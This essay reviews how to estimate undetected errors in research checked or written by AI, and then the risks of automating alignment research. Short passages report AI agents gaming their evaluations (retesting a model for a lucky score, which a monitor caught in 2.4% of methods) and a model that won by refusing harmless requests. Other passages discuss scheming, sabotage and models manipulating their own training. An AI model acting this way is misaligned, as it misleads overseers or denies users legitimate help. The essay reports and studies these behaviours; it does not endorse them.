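Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They tested models that are now about two years old on multiple-choice questions, so we can't infer how often today's AI reviewers overlook the same flaw in a paper. But if the trend has continued, capture–recapture with two AI reviewers will increasingly underestimate the number of missed errors.

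An AI reviewer may also be too lenient with work by a similar model. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama answered more of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). If an agent writes a paper and similar models review it, they may all accept the same false step.

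The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reviewers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, two differently built systems overlapped little more than chance would predict on two types of error, but in Litvak's test, rerunning the same model added nothing. If GPT-5.5 caught the same 71 of 100 planted errors on each of two runs, capture–recapture would estimate a total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71 errors, leaving out the 29 it had missed. An editor using two AI reviewers this way should first measure k for that pair with planted errors.

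### Auditing a random sample in depth

Another method is to audit a random sample of accepted papers much more thoroughly than the original reviewers did. The auditor gets the code, data and logs, reruns the experiments and reads the cited sources. If 8 of 100 papers turn out to have a serious error, the best estimate of the share of all accepted papers with such an error is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. This share is different from the undetected error rate.

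Showing that errors are rare takes a large sample. Suppose 1% of accepted papers contain a serious error. The chance that 300 sampled papers are all sound is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if an auditor checks 300 papers and finds no serious errors, we can be 95% confident that the share of flawed papers is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean audits gives the approximate upper limit, so 30 clean audits show only that the share is below about 10%. If the auditor finds one flawed paper among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it back below 1% would take about 470 audits in total, with no second flawed paper.

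All this assumes that the auditor misses nothing. If 1% of papers have a serious error and the auditor catches only half of these errors, the auditor will find one in 0.5% of papers. At that catch rate, 300 clean audits show only that fewer than 2% of papers have a serious error, and it would take about 600 to show that fewer than 1% do. No number of audits can rule out errors that leave no trace in the material, such as failed attempts that an agent deleted. Estimating the auditor's catch rate requires something like a planted-error test, with all the problems that involves.

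AI agents make audits like this more practical. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) examined a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the conference's main programme. An agent called AuditOwl compared each paper's claims with its code, and a separate step tried to refute each finding. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and called 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

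Most of AuditOwl's findings are real, but this does not show how many problems it missed or how many papers are wrong. Most of the discrepancies were incomplete code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Some would undermine a main claim, but many would not.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports an audit of 135 papers written by AI agents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of the papers (84%), and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The 84% figure is closer to a measure of error frequency than of undetected errors, because the papers had not been through a journal's review. An integrity defect is also not necessarily a serious error in the strict sense.

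### Failed reproductions and errors

The audit of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, shows how hard it is to turn rerun results into an error rate. In July 2026, SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had AI agents examine all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with each paper's claims. SAI completed this process for 105 papers.

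The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. 机器之心 reports these counts out of the 105 papers, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, the 8 papers are less than a tenth of the total.

This does not mean that nine in ten papers are wrong. The typical paper's score was 28% to 30%, but it rose to 42% to 50% after SAI excluded experiments that the agents did not run, stopped early, or lacked the hardware for. In other cases, files were missing, instructions were incomplete, or the code depended on software that no longer worked. Four papers used models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly, though the original results may still be correct.

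Other failures are much better evidence of error. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of its parameters trained, about eight times as many. Another paper printed a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the numbers. The scores might be genuine, but readers can't check them.

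An auditor should sort failed reproductions into claims that the evidence contradicts, claims that lack evidence, and claims that the auditor could not test. Suppose an audit of 100 papers fails to reproduce the main claim in 60. In 10 of these, the code ran and gave a clearly different result. In 15, it ran but did not cover the claim. In the other 35, computing time ran out or files were missing. The failure rate is 60%, but the audit has found good evidence of a serious error in only 10 papers. It is still unknown how many of the other 50 have serious errors.

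When an audit appears to contradict a paper, the auditor is sometimes at fault. The AI model host Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. For about 23% of the papers, a team's results contradicted or cast doubt on at least one claim. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so in many of those cases at least one team must have made a mistake or tested something different.

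Successful reproductions can mislead too. If test data leaked into a model's training, for example, rerunning the code will produce the same inflated score.

Cost limits how many papers anyone can rerun. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the typical oral paper, more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. The expensive papers raise the average to at least $36,000, so full audits of 300 similar papers would cost more than $10 million. An auditor could save money by skipping the expensive papers, but the sample would no longer be random, and the result couldn't be used to estimate errors in large experiments. Skipping papers without public code, which made up more than a third of the 168, would cause the same kind of problem.

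### Waiting for later evidence

Other researchers find some errors when they repeat an experiment, try to use a result, or recheck old papers with better tools. An estimate of the total number of errors based on these discoveries has to allow for errors that will be found later.

Suppose a journal published 1,000 papers in 2023, and readers have so far found serious errors in 15. For papers from the early 2010s, about half of the errors known today were found within three years. If the same holds for the 2023 papers, readers will eventually find errors in about 30. But if AI tools have sped up the search, so that readers now find 90% of such errors within three years, they will eventually find errors in only about 17. Both estimates leave out errors that nobody will ever find. A fair comparison between years should use papers of the same age that readers have searched equally hard.

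An error can take a very long time to find. 程 describes a chemist, Pios, at Zhejiang Lab in China, whose AI model predicted boiling points that conflicted with a 75-year-old database. Pios assumed the model was wrong, but traced the database's values to their original sources and found that the model was right. Further checks revealed an error in an authoritative measurement about a century old. Other researchers had been relying on these numbers for decades.

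Pios found the errors because a new prediction happened to conflict with the old values. Most papers never get a test like this. Researchers tend to recheck results that are famous, surprising or useful to them, and they need code and data to do it. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the problems people report with code on GitHub as evidence of what prevents reproduction. Many reports may mean that the code is bad or that many people use it, and code without reports may have no users.

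Estimating the error rate from only the papers that readers chose to recheck can badly distort the result. Suppose readers recheck 100 of 1,000 papers because something looked suspicious, and 30 turn out to be seriously wrong. Applying that 30% rate to all 1,000 papers gives 300. If only 5% of the other 900 are seriously wrong, the true total is 75. The bias can also make research look too reliable, if only careful authors share enough material for anyone to check their work.

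Most papers have no known errors because few people have looked for any. A paper that has survived a determined attempt to refute it deserves more trust than one that nobody has checked. In 1953, for example, the geochemist Clair Patterson dated the Earth at 4.5 billion years, 1.2 billion more than earlier estimates, and able critics worked hard to prove the number wrong and failed (The New York Times, 2026).

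### Rechecking old papers with newer models

AI agents can reduce the selection problem by rechecking papers that nobody suspects. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an agent on the code and data of 4,452 published articles from five economics journals in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. The agent flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, about 78%. These flags show where to look for errors, but the 78% is not an error rate. The sample excludes articles without published code and data, and a discrepancy can be as minor as a wrong digit in an appendix.

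Rechecking also helps estimate what share of flawed papers the original reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers of 200 papers in 2023 found serious errors in 12 and accepted the other 188. A newer model rechecks all 188, and experts confirm serious errors in 18 of the papers it flags. At least 30 of the 200 papers were therefore flawed, so the reviewers caught at most 40% of them (12 of 30). If the newer model catches 90% of serious errors, about 20 of the 188 accepted papers were flawed, and the reviewers caught about 38% (12 of 32).

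Newer models can catch many more errors in such a recheck. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the share of errors caught by the best model on a policy research benchmark rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. But if models' mistakes are becoming more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, newer models may miss the same errors as older ones. Models' training data may also have included an old paper's known flaws.

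### What a claim of falling error rates should report

Anyone who says that serious errors have become rarer should report, for each period they compare, at least how many papers they checked, how they chose them, how many had a confirmed serious error, and what share of serious errors the checker catches. They should also audit a random sample of the papers that passed the check. The table gives invented figures for a conference.

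| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked, chosen at random | 500 | 500 |
| Papers with a confirmed serious error | 30 | 15 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 60% | 50% |
| Estimated papers with a serious error | 50 | 30 |
| Estimated error frequency | 10% | 6% |

Reported errors fell by half, but the estimated error frequency fell by only two-fifths, because the checker also caught a smaller share of the planted errors. If it really caught only 30% of serious errors in 2026, 50 papers (15 / 0.3) were flawed, as many as the year before.

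The checker and its instructions should be the same in both years. The three general models Zubeldia and colleagues tested with identical prompts differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught, so changing the model could easily produce a larger difference than any change in the papers.

The deep audit tests whether the share of planted errors the checker catches is a good estimate of the share of real errors it catches. In 2026, 485 papers passed the check. If the checker caught half of the serious errors, 15 of those papers are flawed, and a deep audit of 300 should find about 9. If it caught only 30%, 35 are flawed, and the audit should find about 22.

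## Undetected errors in AI alignment research

In most fields, later research exposes some of the errors that reviewers miss. In AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, that correction may come too late. Developers use the findings to decide whether a new system is safe to release, and a wrong decision could do serious harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

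Some alignment researchers want AI agents to do a growing share of this work. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the main reason is that human researchers are too few and too slow to do it all in time. Making a superintelligent system safe could take an enormous amount of research, and there may be little time if AI systems are already speeding up the development of more capable ones.

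Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how such a programme might run. Developers start with an agent that they have good reason to think is not scheming. This agent helps them study its successor, and they combine the results into an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, they deploy the successor, which then helps them assess the next model. With each generation, the agents do more of the work, from running experiments to choosing research directions and writing the assessment.

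Bowkis and colleagues examine how alignment research done by AI agents could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong, even when no agent is scheming. They set aside two other ways the research could fail. An agent could deliberately sabotage it, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the developers would at least know they had failed.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggests that honest mistakes may be a more serious problem than bad motives. If a model aims mostly to appear successful, people can notice this on easy tasks, where they can see what it is doing. A model that aims to succeed but lacks the ability may produce flawed solutions whose errors neither people nor the model itself can detect.

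### Tasks that people judge badly

The argument begins with a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, since anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even without being able to write down a rule for it. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

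Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of these tasks because nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe. A direct test would require developers to give the system the opportunity to cause one. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model's network, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

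Even routine work involves such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

The paper uses nineteenth-century physics to show that experts can misjudge research for a long time. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and eventually gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers do.

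If people misjudge a task, training an AI for their approval does little to remove the errors they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be mostly ones that reviewers miss, and they expect unfamiliar kinds of error to make this problem worse.

This step is plausible, but it concerns which errors remain rather than how many. Errors in AI-generated research may well be harder to detect than those in human research, yet the undetected error rate could still fall if agents made far fewer errors. Bowkis and colleagues measured neither detectability nor error frequency, and they conclude only that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent work by people.

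The remaining premise is that an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone corrects the mistake. By contrast, physicists could discard the aether because experiments kept testing it and a wrong theory of light endangered nobody.

This premise is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. When a weaker model misbehaves after release, developers can retrain it and learn from the experience. The whole argument is therefore more worrying if those lessons don't apply to much more capable models.

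### Combining studies that share a flaw

Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and any one of them would be enough if it were sound. Each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten studies are flawed is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is 10%, so the other nine studies add no protection beyond the first.

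Even a small risk shared by several studies can greatly raise the chance that all of them are wrong. Suppose ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, and separate flaws bring each study's total risk of being wrong to 10%. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 1%, a hundred million times as high as it would be if the studies' risks were independent. The shared assumption accounts for nearly all of that chance, even though it contributes only about a tenth of each study's risk.

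Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant behaves like a character it learned to play from human writing. Researchers might write each paper carefully and report its uncertainty honestly, but it would be an error to count the ten papers as separate evidence. A reviewer who checked every paper perfectly could still approve a badly wrong assessment based on them.

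Studies can share flaws because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or the whole field uses the same methods. AI reviewers may also share blind spots. Some of these links, such as a shared technique, are easy to find, but others are not.

Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal a link between their errors. Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of a flaw, and the third is flawed exactly when the other two are both flawed or both sound. Any two of them look independent, yet all three are flawed 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. A new ability in a model can also suddenly create a link. If a model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

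People who know that AI-written studies contain hidden errors may trust each one less, but this does not make up for overlooking what the studies share. If the assessors in the example doubled their estimate of each study's risk to 20% and still treated the studies as independent, they would put the chance that all ten fail at about one in ten million, when the true figure could be 10% or more. Hidden errors could therefore still lead to false confidence, not just wasted research.

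The plan to let each model help assess its successor has a different weakness, because every assessment has to be right. If each of ten successive assessments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors instead had a shared cause, so that either all ten assessments made the same mistake or none did, the chance would be only 5%.

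### Feedback in capabilities research

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, also contains hidden errors, but researchers can often detect a bad idea because the model performs worse. Charlie Griffin (2026) explains the difference in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to test whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold in people.

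Even fairly direct feedback on capabilities is relatively safe. A company can let a model trade with pretend money and then with real money, and a failure costs the company money or gets it into legal trouble. By contrast, the most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to build one and see what it does. Griffin adds that although feedback on capabilities is safer, more capable systems may still be dangerous.

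A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by measures such as revenue, while people have to judge alignment themselves and may do it badly.

The contrast between capabilities and alignment research is less sharp for much of today's work. Carlsmith separates work that aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, from ordinary experimental science and from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Capabilities research includes a lot of the first kind of work, but it also needs experimental judgement. Much alignment research is also experimental, and its experiments are often faster and cheaper than those in biology or physics.

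Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI-written science, and their methods might work for alignment. The harder cases are conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for or whether a collection of experiments shows that a model is safe. A flawed safety assessment may also cause harm that a company can't undo, unlike a failed training run, which it can repeat.

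### Judging the work and judging how it was made

A reader can evaluate a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and how carefully other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused. Most judgements combine the two. For example, an employer who reviews a programmer's code may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so the review is good enough only if the employer has reason to think the programmer is honest.

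Process-focused evaluation of an AI agent means studying how it behaves on tasks that people can check and, where possible, what happens inside the model. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on the problems they can grade will also do well at level 3.

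This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues. If there is strong evidence that an agent rarely makes serious errors, reviewers don't need to catch almost every one. But the evidence is indirect. The agent could become unreliable at level 3, where nobody could detect it, and evidence that an agent is honest doesn't show that its judgement is good.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that the company's models had become much better behaved over six months of 2025. The main evidence was automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data had also nearly eliminated agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent acts against the people it works for.

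Leike's plan requires people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Since this model would be at about human level, they could still understand its work. The model could then help with the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, which people would not have to solve themselves.

Leike concedes that current methods work partly because people can still understand what models do, and that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But Leike thinks that much of alignment research does not need such progress, because researchers have found ways to measure success. Where judgement is still necessary, models could try many ideas, pick out the most interesting results and replicate them many times.

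Replication would remove many accidental errors, but ten replications by the same model could all rely on the same false assumption. Leike also says that decisions requiring research judgement take up only a small part of researchers' time, but deciding that the evidence is good enough might take one afternoon and matter more than months of routine work.

The disagreement is not mainly about today's models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

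### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on the measurable kind of alignment research that Leike has in mind. The agents had to use further training to reduce ten problems, including deception, made-up claims, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, Chen and colleagues chose a small, publicly available model that still had plenty of room to improve.

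Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, shared their results and proposed training methods, each of which got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

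It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so agents had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

The agents never saw the test questions and did not know which additional benchmark the researchers had held back. An AI monitor read each method's code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

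For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and automated audits found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues point out both limitations.

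In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to the proposal that models should help align their successors. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

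### What the benchmarks leave unchecked

A method can score well on one benchmark but improve little on others. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the team had not optimised for. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem, but only for failures that somebody has thought to measure.

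The checks for side effects were also weak. The models' ability to follow instructions fell with all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems. Every method passed the check because it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could have been chance, but a fall with all ten methods looks like a consistent side effect.

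Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in the audits either. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. Optimising beyond the middle of the ranking therefore produced no visible gain. The researchers made this comparison for only two problems, and on the other, the winner did slightly better than the mid-ranked method.

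In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best version that passed every check scored 21.61 on the combined safety measure. Another version scored 48.02, the highest of all, but failed because it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this shortcut and tested for it, and without that test the worse model would have ranked first.

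Another monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the study does not estimate how much it missed.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extended training on other tasks, or how the models behave in real use. They chose these problems partly because success can be measured with a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The study supports Leike's view that agents can do useful work where success is measurable, but it does little to test Bowkis and colleagues' argument about the judgements that remain when success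 can't be measured.

### Proposed remedies

Better human review would help with those judgements. Developers could choose and train reviewers more carefully, have agents point out the most important decisions, or organise structured discussions among experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to fall short as the research gets harder, so they focus on training agents to make good judgements.

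One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. And someone has to be able to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill has carried over.

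The other approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people supervise work that they couldn't judge alone. An agent might break a large question into smaller ones, or two agents might debate until they narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can check. However, some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is. Existing methods also have no good way of combining uncertain answers that share assumptions.

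To make the combining easier, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to read. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. But this score measures how well the new studies preserve the old conclusions, so it could be perfect even if a shared false assumption had made all those conclusions wrong.

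Researchers can test oversight methods on questions with known answers. They could give non-experts a task that experts can judge and see whether AI help brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'. They could also use completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether AI helps people find them.

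Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar contest for alignment research, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also using AI, looks for them. This would give the first catch rates for the kind of research their argument is about, though only for errors the first team thought of. They also want to test whether agents can accurately predict linked events, because treating linked studies as independent makes an assessment overconfident.

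None of the later work described here includes these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested whether improvements carried over to new benchmarks and larger models, but they could score the results in every case.
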